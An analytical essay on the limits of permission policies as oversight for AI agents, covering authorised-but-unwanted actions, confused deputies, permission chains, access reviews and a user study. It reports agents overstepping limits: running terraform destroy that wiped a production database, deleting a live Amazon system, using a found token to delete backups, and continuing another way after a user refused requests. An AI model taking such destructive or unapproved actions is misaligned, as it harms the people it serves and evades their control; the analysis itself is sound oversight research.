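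## Permitted actions that nobody asked for

The rule for `logs-*/2024-*` covers only files that the job is meant to delete. But suppose a customer is suing the company over payments that failed in 2024, and the company's lawyers need that year's payment logs. The agent is still allowed to delete them under the rule, and deleting them is part of the job as the company worded it.

Removing excess permissions cannot prevent this deletion. Treating policy approval as oversight also assumes that a policy can check whatever makes an action acceptable, but the storage rule cannot check whether a lawyer needs the file.

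### Authorised, required and wanted

An action is authorised if the policy permits it. It is required if the agent needs it to finish the task as the user worded it. It is wanted if the user would agree to it knowing the relevant facts. Unlike authority in agency law, authorisation in this sense does not depend on what the user wants.

With the original `logs-*` rule, the storage agent could attempt any of these:

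| Action | Authorised | Required | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a website log from March 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete an empty file that a failed upload left in `logs-web` last week | yes | no | yes |
| Delete last week's payment log | yes | no | no |
| Delete a 2024 payment log that the lawyers need | yes | yes | no |
| Delete old logs in an area called `weblogs` | no | yes | yes |
| Delete a signed contract | no | no | no |

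The policy rightly stops the agent from deleting the contract. It also stops the agent from cleaning `weblogs`, which delays the work, but someone will notice and can widen the rule. Deleting the empty file is overreach because it goes beyond the task, although the company would probably be glad to be rid of the file.

Last week's payment log and the lawyers' log are both deleted against the company's wishes, but for different reasons. The job never called for deleting last week's log, so a narrower rule that allowed only what the job requires would save it. To save the lawyers' log, which the job does require deleting, someone has to realise that the job itself is wrong.

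### When a wanted and an unwanted action match the same rule

The software that enforces a policy examines certain features of each action, such as the tool's name, the text of a command or the path of a file. It then works out a decision from those features alone. If two actions have the same features, they get the same decision:

```text
if features(a) = features(b), then decision(a) = decision(b)
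```

If the user wants action a but not action b, and the two are identical on every feature the policy tests, the policy can only allow both, deny both or ask a person about both. Adding rules that test the same features doesn't change this. Asking can help, because the person may know something the software does not test, but then the wanted action also needs approval each time.

For example, a developer allows `git push origin main`, which uploads an agent's latest code to the project's shared repository. On Monday the agent runs the command while the repository is private, so only colleagues can read the code. On Tuesday a colleague makes the repository public. On Wednesday the agent runs the same command and publishes its new code to everyone. Whether a repository is public is a server setting that doesn't appear in the command, so no rule about the command's text can allow Monday's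 upload and block Wednesday's.

An organisation could write a hook that checks whether the repository is public or private before each upload. Its policy could then treat the two differently, but it would still fail to distinguish some other actions. In an open-source project, for example, developers want the agent to publish ordinary code but not a file with a customer's password in it. If the policy tests only the command and the repository's visibility, both uploads get the same decision.

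The lawsuit is a different problem because the file names do differ. The company could protect the evidence with a rule that denies deletion in `logs-payments`. But the name doesn't show that lawyers need the files, so someone has to know about the lawsuit, find the evidence and add the rule before the agent starts work. Until then, `logs-*` matches both `logs-payments` and `logs-web`.

### Damage done with valid permissions

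In February 2026, an agent destroyed a company's systems with a command that would have been harmless minutes earlier. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes letting Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform's state file lists the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

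Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without copying the state file, so Terraform had no record of his existing systems and the agent started creating duplicates. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the systems behind his online course platform.

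The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account.

Grigorev had approved the removal of some duplicates, and with the earlier state file the command would have removed them and left the course platform alone. A rule that tests the command's text would either allow it in both cases or block it in both. Per-action approval might not have saved the database either, since Grigorev read the agent's explanation and found it convincing. He had also rejected the agent's advice to keep the new project separate from the course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake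 on the new laptop, while Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform commands to the agent. He now reviews Terraform's list of planned changes and runs the commands himself.

The cause of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 is in dispute. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon says the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

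Both explanations can be true. The role allowed the deletion, and according to the Financial Times, the agent chose to delete the system. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, so excess permission was at least part of the problem, and a narrower role might have prevented the outage. Amazon has a reason to blame the settings because it sells Kiro, but its remedy does address the role by requiring a second reviewer for access to live systems.

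Software can also accept a permission as valid when nobody approved it. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, after finding an access token in an unrelated file. The hosting service accepted the token and ran the deletion without a confirmation step.

### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity, a permission can be acceptable in one setting and not in another because whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of each setting. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to pass the same results to the patient's employer.

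*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) says that whether a program's access to data is appropriate depends on the context of the request, the role the program is playing, and the type of data. It found that no permission system in use at the time took all three into account. In the repository example, the program and the type of data stay the same from Monday to Wednesday, and only the context changes.

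Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, applied the theory to phones. They lent 36 people phones to use as their main phones for a week, and recorded each time an app used a permission. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About three-quarters of the requests came when the person had no clear sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

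The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading the person's location or text messages. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%.

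The apps already held the permissions, so all 149 requests were authorised. In 79 cases, the person thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of those from apps running unseen in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues built statistical models of these decisions. For requests made while the screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission made the model slightly worse, even though Android had asked people to approve access by type of data. The type mattered more for requests made while the screen was off.

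Asking people the first time an app wants some data would not solve this. Someone may let an app read their location while they are using it, then be surprised that it keeps reading it overnight. Asking every time would be unworkable because apps used the 12 sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour.

The 35% figure should be treated with some caution. Participants answered after the fact, and saying "block" had no consequences for them. In earlier research by others, withholding data from apps or giving them fake data broke about a third of the apps tested, so some participants may have objected to requests that the app needed. The researchers chose requests to cover a variety of apps and permissions, so the figure does not describe all requests. But participants objected to so many authorised requests that these problems are unlikely to explain all the objections.

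### Agents that did more than people asked

Developers who use coding agents report the same gap between what they permit and what they intend. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the project's introductory file. Both agents stayed within their permissions.

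A third interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A person who refuses an action may want to rule out only that action or the whole approach behind it. In the researchers' example, a user might forbid an agent to read a password file, or to attempt anything that needs the password. A deny rule that names the file expresses only the first prohibition.

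These are a few people's recollections, and they cannot show how often agents overreach. The researchers removed a survey question about unexpected behaviour because the fixed answers were too restrictive. But 107 of the survey's participants answered questions about how they decide on permission requests. The last column here is a judgement about rules that match command names and file paths, not a survey result:

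| What affects the decision | Share who chose it | Can such a rule test it? |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% | mostly |
| More likely to grant clearly limited access | 81.3% | yes |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% | mostly |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% | no |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% | no |

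Rules can therefore express much of what people look for, but not whether an action suits the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. Deleting a file is much less serious if a backup exists, but the delete command looks the same either way.

People's answers also change with circumstances that have nothing to do with the action. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and some interviewees were less attentive when a sandbox limited what the agent could reach. One stopped caring after many similar requests, and another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver work. The same person might refuse the same request on a quieter day, so a run of approvals is weak evidence of a lasting preference. The researchers warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish for the system to make the same decision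 in future.

All of this is self-reported, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read requests. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could try to predict a user's decisions from earlier ones, taking account of the setting each time. To test this, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025). For each of 20 requests, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could always allow it, never allow it, or allow or refuse it once and have the assistant ask again next time. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did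 not need.

People often authorised more than the task required. All but 3% shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the right decision about every item. When people wrongly believed the task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. So their permissions reflected their guesses about how the assistant worked as well as their feelings about privacy.

People's preferences also varied within the same kind of task. For travel requests, they chose "always share" in 44% of cases involving their calendar but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for "travel data" would cover both. In an experiment where people set their own rules for agents, broad categories also included both actions they wanted and actions they didn't.

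Wu and colleagues then built a program that predicts a person's choices from their earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest.

Those scores are less impressive given that a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time, because "share" was the correct answer in 69% of the test data. With no record of the person's earlier decisions, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%. A record of one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so it was learning something about each person. But even with the full record, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. For one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right only 49% of the time.

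The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. The researchers left out answers that asked the assistant to check again next time, which were more than half of the answers about data the task needed. The 85.1% therefore measures only how well the program predicts settled preferences. Wu and colleagues call the predictor a proof of concept and suggest that people handle uncertain requests themselves. Participants also made hypothetical choices about sharing data, which are weak evidence of whether they would let an agent delete a database.

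A predictor used at work would also learn from tired or rushed approvals, so it could match a person's past clicks and still allow actions they do not want.

### Adding conditions to the rules

A defender of standing policies could reply that these problems come from crude rules. If a rule cannot separate wanted from unwanted actions, its author can add the feature that distinguishes them. Many developers would welcome that: 56.1% of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted finer controls over permissions or resources. If the storage company's software could test the right facts, its rule might become:

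```text
allow deletion in logs-*
  if the file is more than a year old
  and no lawyer has marked it "keep"
  and, for a file in logs-payments,
      the accounts for that month are closed
```

This rule would save last week's payment log, and the evidence too if the lawyers had marked it. It matches what the company wants much better than `logs-*` does. An approver may even find it easier to understand, because it states the age limit they had in mind.

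The rule still depends on the lawyers having marked the right files, because the agent can delete any file they have not yet marked. The company could instead allow deletion only after a lawyer has cleared a file, which would protect the evidence but make the lawyers approve every old log. An approver also has to think of a condition before adding it, and one who has never heard of the lawsuit has no reason to include a "keep" mark at all.

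Each condition also gives the approver more to work out. The longer storage rule depends on four yes-or-no facts about a file: whether it is old enough, whether a lawyer has marked it, whether it is in `logs-payments` and whether the accounts are closed. These make 16 combinations, and ten such facts would make 1,024. Many combinations lead to the same decision, but the approver has to work out which ones. In the experiment by Vatsa and colleagues, many people misread policies even without conditions like these. So conditions that bring a rule closer to what the approver wants can also make it harder for them to know what it permits.

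Some features are also hard to turn into conditions. Whether an action fits the task, for example, depends on what the user asked for and what they meant by it. Automated reviewers consider this context, but this again makes the approver depend on a model's interpretation. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* describes a compromise in which the system decides clear cases and asks a person only when it cannot decide. This reduces the number of requests, but it relies on the system to identify the unclear cases. A program with no information about the lawsuit would treat a 2024 payment log as a clear case and delete it.

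For the storage company, the age limit and the "keep" mark are worth adding. Both are easy to explain, and without either one the company could lose files it cannot replace. The condition about closed accounts is harder to justify, because few payment logs more than a year old will belong to a month whose accounts are still open. Every approver would have to read and understand the condition to protect those few.

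## Permitted actions in combination and over time

Suppose the company adds the age limit and the "keep" mark. The storage rule now uses better facts about each file, but it still applies to each deletion separately, possibly months after someone approved the rule. Treating policy approval as oversight also assumes that actions acceptable one by one remain acceptable in combination and over time. That assumption fails when the agent deletes both copies of the same log. The rule will also stay in effect after the company's storage, its needs and the agent have changed.

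### A hundred purchases at $49

A company lets an agent buy office supplies without asking, as long as each purchase costs less than $50. The approver probably pictures a few small orders. The same rule permits a hundred orders at $49, or $4,900 in total, because the software compares each price with $50 and keeps no record of earlier orders. For any policy that works this way:

```text
a sequence of actions is permitted
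  if every action in it is permitted
```

The costs of purchases add up, but in other cases one action changes the effect of the next. A customer support agent may need to read private customer records and post answers on a public forum. Reading a record reveals nothing outside the company, and most posts are harmless. But if the agent reads a customer's address and then posts it, the two permitted actions together cause a data breach. The order matters because the agent could not have revealed the address in a post it made before reading the record.

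An approver could check short sequences of permitted actions in advance, but there are too many long ones. A policy with 40 permitted actions allows 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples, including repeats. At ten seconds each, the pairs would take about four and a half hours to check and the triples more than a week without a break. An agent's job can easily take ten steps, and there are about ten quadrillion sequences of that length. The real totals are higher still, because a single permitted action such as "delete a file in `logs-*`" covers hundreds of files.

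The approver doesn't have to check every pair, since most are obviously harmless. If five of the 40 actions read private data and three publish something, they can check just 15 pairs for leaks. But this works only for dangers they have already thought of. Someone looking for leaks would not notice that the agent can delete both copies of a log.

### The confused deputy

Combining one person's request with someone else's permission can also cause harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost its billing records in the late 1970s. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, write files in a protected folder so that it could keep statistics there. Customers using the compiler could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in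 the same folder, and the compiler wrote the debugging output over the bills.

The operating system let this happen because the compiler had permission to write to the folder. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

The obvious repairs did not work well. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed, and blocking the whole folder would have stopped people who had good reason to write there. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee the problem, whoever granted that permission would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

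An agent with its own cloud role can become a confused deputy too. Suppose an intern who has no permission to delete payment logs asks the storage agent to delete one. AWS checks the agent's role, which permits the deletion, and has no information about the intern. An outsider could attempt the same deletion by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads. In its blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep predicts that agents will make such cases far more common.

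Tymshare first changed its system so that a program could choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and had none for the billing file. Likewise, to have the agent delete payment logs, the intern would have to pass it a permission that the intern does not have.

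Hardy worked for a company with a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in this remedy, but his reasoning holds up regardless. Agents may be harder to repair than compilers, however. A compiler has separate code for statistics and for debugging output, and a programmer can attach a different permission to each. An agent's model receives its instructions, a colleague's request and the contents of a web page together as text, so it may be unclear whose authority a tool call should use. Capabilities would also not stop the support agent from posting a customer's address, because that agent is meant to have access to both the records and the forum.

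### Whether a permission can ever spread

Permissions can also change as people and programs use them, for example when the owner of a file lets a colleague read it. An approver might want to know whether an agent could ever gain a permission it lacks today. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no single procedure can answer this question for every system.

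Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then makes its changes, which can include adding or deleting a right and creating or destroying a user or file. A simple command looks like this:

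```text
share(owner, friend, file):
  if owner has "own" for file
  then give friend "read" for file
```

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. Many leaks are legitimate, such as sharing a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing from the table everyone trusted not to pass the right on, then checking whether it could still leak.

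The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. A chain of entries stands for the program's memory, the rights in each entry record what that piece of memory holds, and each command carries out one step of the program. Harrison and colleagues arranged the table so that a particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever reach that state. A procedure that could always detect leaks would be able to determine this, so it cannot exist.

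For some restricted systems, a computer can always determine whether a leak is possible. It can do so if each command makes only one change, because there is a limit to the length of the shortest sequence that causes a leak. But a command in such a system could not create a file and also make its creator the owner, and Harrison and colleagues thought these systems unrealistic. Forbidding the creation of new users and files also makes the question answerable. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, for which the time needed to find the answer grows only in proportion to the system's size. Forbidding deletion does not make the question answerable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

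| System | Can a computer always find out whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | no |
| Nothing is ever deleted | no |
| Each command makes one change | yes, but probably very slowly in the worst case |
| No new users or files | yes, but probably very slowly in the worst case |
| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system | yes, quickly |

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was the assumption, in the proof about commands that make a single change, that deletions never matter. A deletion can make a leak possible because, under the paper's definition, a right leaks even if a command is only restoring it after someone deleted it. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the main result still holds. They also proved it for the question an approver is most likely to ask: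 whether a particular user can obtain a particular right to a particular file.

The theorem rules out a single procedure for deciding whether any given system is safe, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is. It also concerns permissions that change. If the storage agent can only delete logs, and nothing it does can alter anyone's permissions, an administrator can work out its permitted set from the current policy. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can create roles, edit policies or share resources, as an agent that manages a cloud account often can.

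A system that is safe in the 1976 sense can still permit harmful combinations of actions. An agent can place a hundred orders at $49 each, or post an address it was allowed to read, without any transfer of rights.

### Tracing chains of cloud permissions

In a cloud account, a few ordinary permissions can combine to give their holder more access than any one of them gives alone. Suppose the storage agent's role can delete logs and switch to a second role, which produces monthly reports and can read signed contracts. The policy attached to the agent's role doesn't list contracts, so even an approver who reads it carefully would not learn that the agent can read them.

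*TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) identifies five general ways for a user or program to gain permissions on AWS. It can request them directly, have another service make the request, join a group or role that already has them, run code inside a program with more permissions, or take over another account's credentials. Companies grant the permissions involved because each of these methods is also part of normal administration. The researchers went through the documentation of more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouped the relevant ones into 219 patterns.

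Their detector draws a map of the account's users, groups, roles and services, with routes along which permissions can pass from one to another. Some routes are open from the start, such as the one from a group to its members. Someone who holds the right permission can open others. The detector first works out what everyone effectively holds:

```text
permissions of B = permissions B already has
                 + permissions of every A with an open route to B
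```

It repeats this calculation until the result stops changing. Then it checks whether an untrusted user or program could use its permissions step by step to open further routes and reach a permission it should not have. In the storage example, the map would show a route from the reporting role to the agent.

Hu and Khurshid use the Capital One breach as an example, saying that the server's role could switch to a second role with access to the stored data. *SkyEye* describes the server's own role retrieving the data, so the sources disagree about whether a second role was involved. If it was, an approver who looked only at the first role would have seen no permission to read customer records.

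Companies cannot assume that a security tool will catch such chains. The researchers compared four existing detectors, and none fully covered any of the five categories. In their tests, their own detector found every chain that the others had missed, including some from real companies. However, they built most of the test cases themselves, and a detector that relies on a hand-made list of patterns needs updating whenever AWS adds an operation that can pass permissions along.

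Unnecessary permissions that can start such a chain are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) found that 18.8% of 789 serverless applications held permissions they did not need and that could help someone gain more. Fewer may have contained a complete chain, because a chain must also lead to something worth reaching.

### Limits on totals and sequences

The simplest remedy for the hundred purchases is a limit on total spending. The company could allow orders under $50 up to a total of $1,000 a month. Google's payment protocol already lets users set a total as well as a price range. The software has to keep a running total, which is easy when every purchase goes through one system. Two agents with separate limits could still spend $2,000 a month between them, which a shared limit would prevent.

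A budget also limits only the quantity it counts. Twenty orders at $49 cost $980, and they could all be for the wrong toner. A limit of 400 deletions a month would stop the storage agent from emptying the archive but would not protect the one log that the lawyers need. Budgets work best when the harm grows with the number of actions.

To prevent the support agent's leak, a rule has to take earlier actions into account. It might block public posts for the rest of a session once the agent has read a private record. This stops the leak, which separate rules for reading and posting would allow, but it also blocks a harmless post about opening hours. If the rule requires a person's approval instead of blocking the post, the agent will send many requests for harmless posts, and approval fatigue will return. The rule would also fail if the agent saved the address in a file and posted it in a new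 session, unless the software tracked the private data into that file.

Sometimes the software only needs to check the current state. For the duplicate logs, it could allow a deletion only while another copy exists. The agent could then delete either copy but not both, and the software wouldn't need a history of the agent's actions.

An automated reviewer that receives the agent's earlier tool calls can evaluate sequences that nobody wrote a rule about. But the reviewer in Claude Code does not receive the tools' output, so its input might show that the agent opened a customer's record without showing that the record contained the address the agent posted next.

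Companies have long guarded against dangerous combinations of permissions among their staff through separation of duties, dividing a critical task so that no one person can complete it. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, gives the example of an accountant who can both record and approve expenses, and could therefore pay herself for invented expenses. A company can declare the two permissions mutually exclusive. It can also list every permission a task requires and set a minimum number of people who must share them.

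The support company could apply the same idea by giving one agent access to the records and another access to the forum. This separation would offer little protection if the first agent could freely send text to the second, as agents that work together usually need to. When the agents belong to different companies, neither company may be able to see the whole sequence of actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can cover.

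These rules also need upkeep. Groll notes that writing them takes legal knowledge and detailed knowledge of the company's software, which usually come from different people, and that the law and the software keep changing. Someone has to recognise a combination as dangerous before they can forbid it. An accountant's two permissions are a well-known example, but a company may learn that a new combination is dangerous only after an agent has used it.

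### How an approval goes out of date

A policy can also become wrong without an unusual combination of actions, for example when the provider changes it. AWS maintains ready-made policies, including one for the role that its automated support systems use in customers' accounts. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS meant that role to see only information about customers' resources, not the contents. At 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021, AWS mistakenly changed the policy to let the role read stored files. It had reversed the change by 08:23 the next morning.

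AWS (2021) said that nobody had used the permission or could have, because only a tightly controlled group of support systems could take on the role, and those systems had no function for opening stored files. This is the company's own version, but it also noted that its changes to such policies are public and that customers' logs record access to their files, so customers could check this account. The mistake probably did no damage, but for one night the policy contained a permission that no customer had approved and AWS had not intended.

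AWS also makes frequent deliberate changes to the same policy. Its change log lists six updates between June 2025 and April 2026, which added 803 permissions. The largest added 257 in one day. AWS gives reasons such as troubleshooting customers' problems, which many customers would probably accept. But a customer who approved the support role in May 2025 would have had to examine about 80 new permissions a month to keep up.

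A policy's reach can also grow while its text stays the same. For example, the storage rule covers `logs-legal` as soon as a colleague creates it. A wildcard for operations also covers any operations the provider later adds to the service. Even a rule without wildcards, such as one for the exact command `npm test`, lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains at the time.

An old policy can become unnecessarily broad when a provider introduces more specific permissions. A developer who granted a broad permission because no narrower one existed could then switch to one of the new ones, but Yeboah-Duako and Datta observe that updating policies is laborious and developers often neglect it.

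An agent's task can change while its old permissions stay in place. Suppose the company uses its agent to cut storage costs by deleting unneeded logs, then later asks it to gather evidence for an audit. Someone adds permission to read the logs for the new task. Nobody removes the existing permission to delete them, because it causes no errors. A mistake that once would have deleted an unneeded log could now destroy the evidence the agent is supposed to collect.

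Finally, the company may replace the agent's model with a more capable one. The permitted set does not change, but the new agent may carry out parts of it that the old one never managed. If an approver accepted a broad role because the old agent could barely finish a clean-up, the approver was relying on that agent's limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that agents' abilities have grown rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering, so a policy written a year ago may well rely on similar limits. An agent that can do longer jobs also has more opportunity to combine actions.

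A better model may also make fewer mistakes and understand a rule's purpose more accurately, so replacing the agent does not always increase the risk. But it makes the approver's old prediction unreliable, since the risk could now be higher or lower than predicted. The same is true of an update that leaves the agent's name unchanged, and the approver may not notice it.

### When managers re-approve permissions

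Many organisations already use access reviews to look for outdated permissions. Managers or system owners go through the permissions people hold and decide which to keep. Regulations in areas such as finance and health care require these reviews, and companies usually hold them at least once a year. In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may have to judge hundreds of thousands of permissions.

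Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about this work. The difficulties they found were the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases, such as an employee temporarily covering for a colleague. A reviewer needs to know the employee's job and access history, as well as what each permission does.

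The best field evidence comes from a European company with more than 15,000 employees, described in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021). Reviewers there revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined, according to *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024). Baumer's team also asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. If that figure held for this company, its reviewers removed at most about one in 19 excessive permissions.

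The comparison is rough because nobody measured how many permissions at that company were excessive. The company reviews permissions regularly, so earlier reviews may have removed the worst cases. As with the 97% approval rate for agents' requests, a low refusal rate does not prove carelessness. Still, the rates of excess permissions measured elsewhere are high enough that 1.2% looks too low.

Some of the specialists' stories do sound like approval fatigue. One specialist required reviewers to write a note about each permission, and a reviewer typed question marks into every box to get past the check. Another said that colleagues filtered the reminder emails and never looked at them again. Baumer and colleagues add that some organisations hold reviews every quarter, although the rules require only one a year, because they fear that too few managers will take part. The extra reviews give managers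 even more to approve.

Managers may also approve permissions for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Groll points out that a manager may not understand what a permission allows, and that revoking one can stop an employee from working, so approval is the easier choice. These studies show that reviews remove few permissions, but none followed the same reviewers through repeated reviews, so they do not show that attention declines from one review to the next.

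Baumer and colleagues tested how people review permissions when they have the necessary information. They asked 102 students to review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half were excessive, and a one-page document explained each team's work well enough to identify them. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. They revoked 44% of the permissions, but left about 19 of the 80 excessive ones in place and removed about nine that employees needed.

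The students revoked far more than the managers did, probably because they knew or could soon tell that the department had many excessive permissions, and had the answers on one page. They also had no colleagues who would complain. Even so, they left about a quarter of the excessive permissions in place. A manager reviewing an agent's access would often know less, since the entry might read only "storage-agent: delete in `logs-*`", the same abstract line that the first approver saw.

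Changing the review screen saved time without doing much for accuracy. Some students saw every permission marked "accept" in advance, some saw every one marked "reject", and the rest saw no preselection:

| Preselected answer | Average time | Share accepted | Excess among permissions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

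Preselecting "reject" made students revoke more permissions, but the extra revocations included some that people needed. The specialists had worried that reviewers would accept whatever the screen suggested, and two students did, one in each group with a preselected answer. Baumer and colleagues tested software from a company that employs two of them, but their modest results were not very favorable to it. Jaferian and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they tested a new interface on 340 people. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

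A completed review can even do harm if it persuades a company that someone has checked its permissions. Groll warns of a false sense of security. An agent's old rule would then have two approvals, and the reviewer might have given the second only because the first existed.

### Approvals with an end date

An expiry date keeps a forgotten rule from staying in force for years. In an access review, a permission usually stays if the manager ignores it. But if the storage rule expires after 90 days and nobody renews it, the agent loses the permission and its next clean-up fails. Someone then has to decide whether the company still needs the rule.

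Expiry suits jobs with a clear end. If the audit finishes in May, the agent's access to the evidence can end then too. For permanent jobs, expiry mostly produces requests for renewal. A company with 25 rules that each last 90 days would have to answer about 100 requests a year, mostly for rules that have caused no visible trouble. Managers could start renewing rules as automatically as they keep permissions in a review.

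Shorter approval periods reduce how long an outdated rule stays in force, but they bring more requests and interrupt more work. A 90-day limit would have made no difference to AWS's mistaken permission, which lasted less than nine hours. A new storage area can also fall under a wildcard the day after a renewal.

A company could instead require a new approval when something relevant changes, such as when someone creates a storage area that matches `logs-*`, AWS edits a policy or the agent gets a new model. The approver would then have a specific reason to look again. Software can detect these three events, but it cannot easily detect that the company has begun to use its old logs as evidence in a lawsuit. For changes like that, a fixed expiry date at least ensures that someone has to decide again, even if that person has not heard about the lawsuit.

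## An experiment on people who set their own rules

An expiry date or a review makes an approver decide again about a rule. The case for policy approval also depends on the approver having decided the first time, so that the rule already settles later cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment in which people outside the software industry wrote rules for an agent and then supervised it. Most of their rules put off the decision until the agent asked, and when it did, they approved more overreach than people who had written no rules.

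### Three ways to supervise the same day

In August 2026, Yan recruited adults in the United States through UserTesting, a company that supplies participants for online studies, and kept 113 of them after applying exclusion criteria set in advance. Each spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which an AI assistant sorted their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

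The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were required for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

The participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

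- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- With an automated reviewer, 44 people answered only the requests that a model passed to them. It allowed eight actions by itself and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- With a standing policy, 35 people first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never", which correspond to allow, ask and deny rules. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

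Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about particular cases, two for each category. In one, they said whether the assistant should buy an optional add-on that they had not requested. These answers did not affect what the assistant did later, but they let Yan compare people's stated preferences with their rules and with their decisions during the day.

### Fewer requests and less protection

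The rules saved people from answering many requests, but the assistant got away with more:

| | Per-action approval | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

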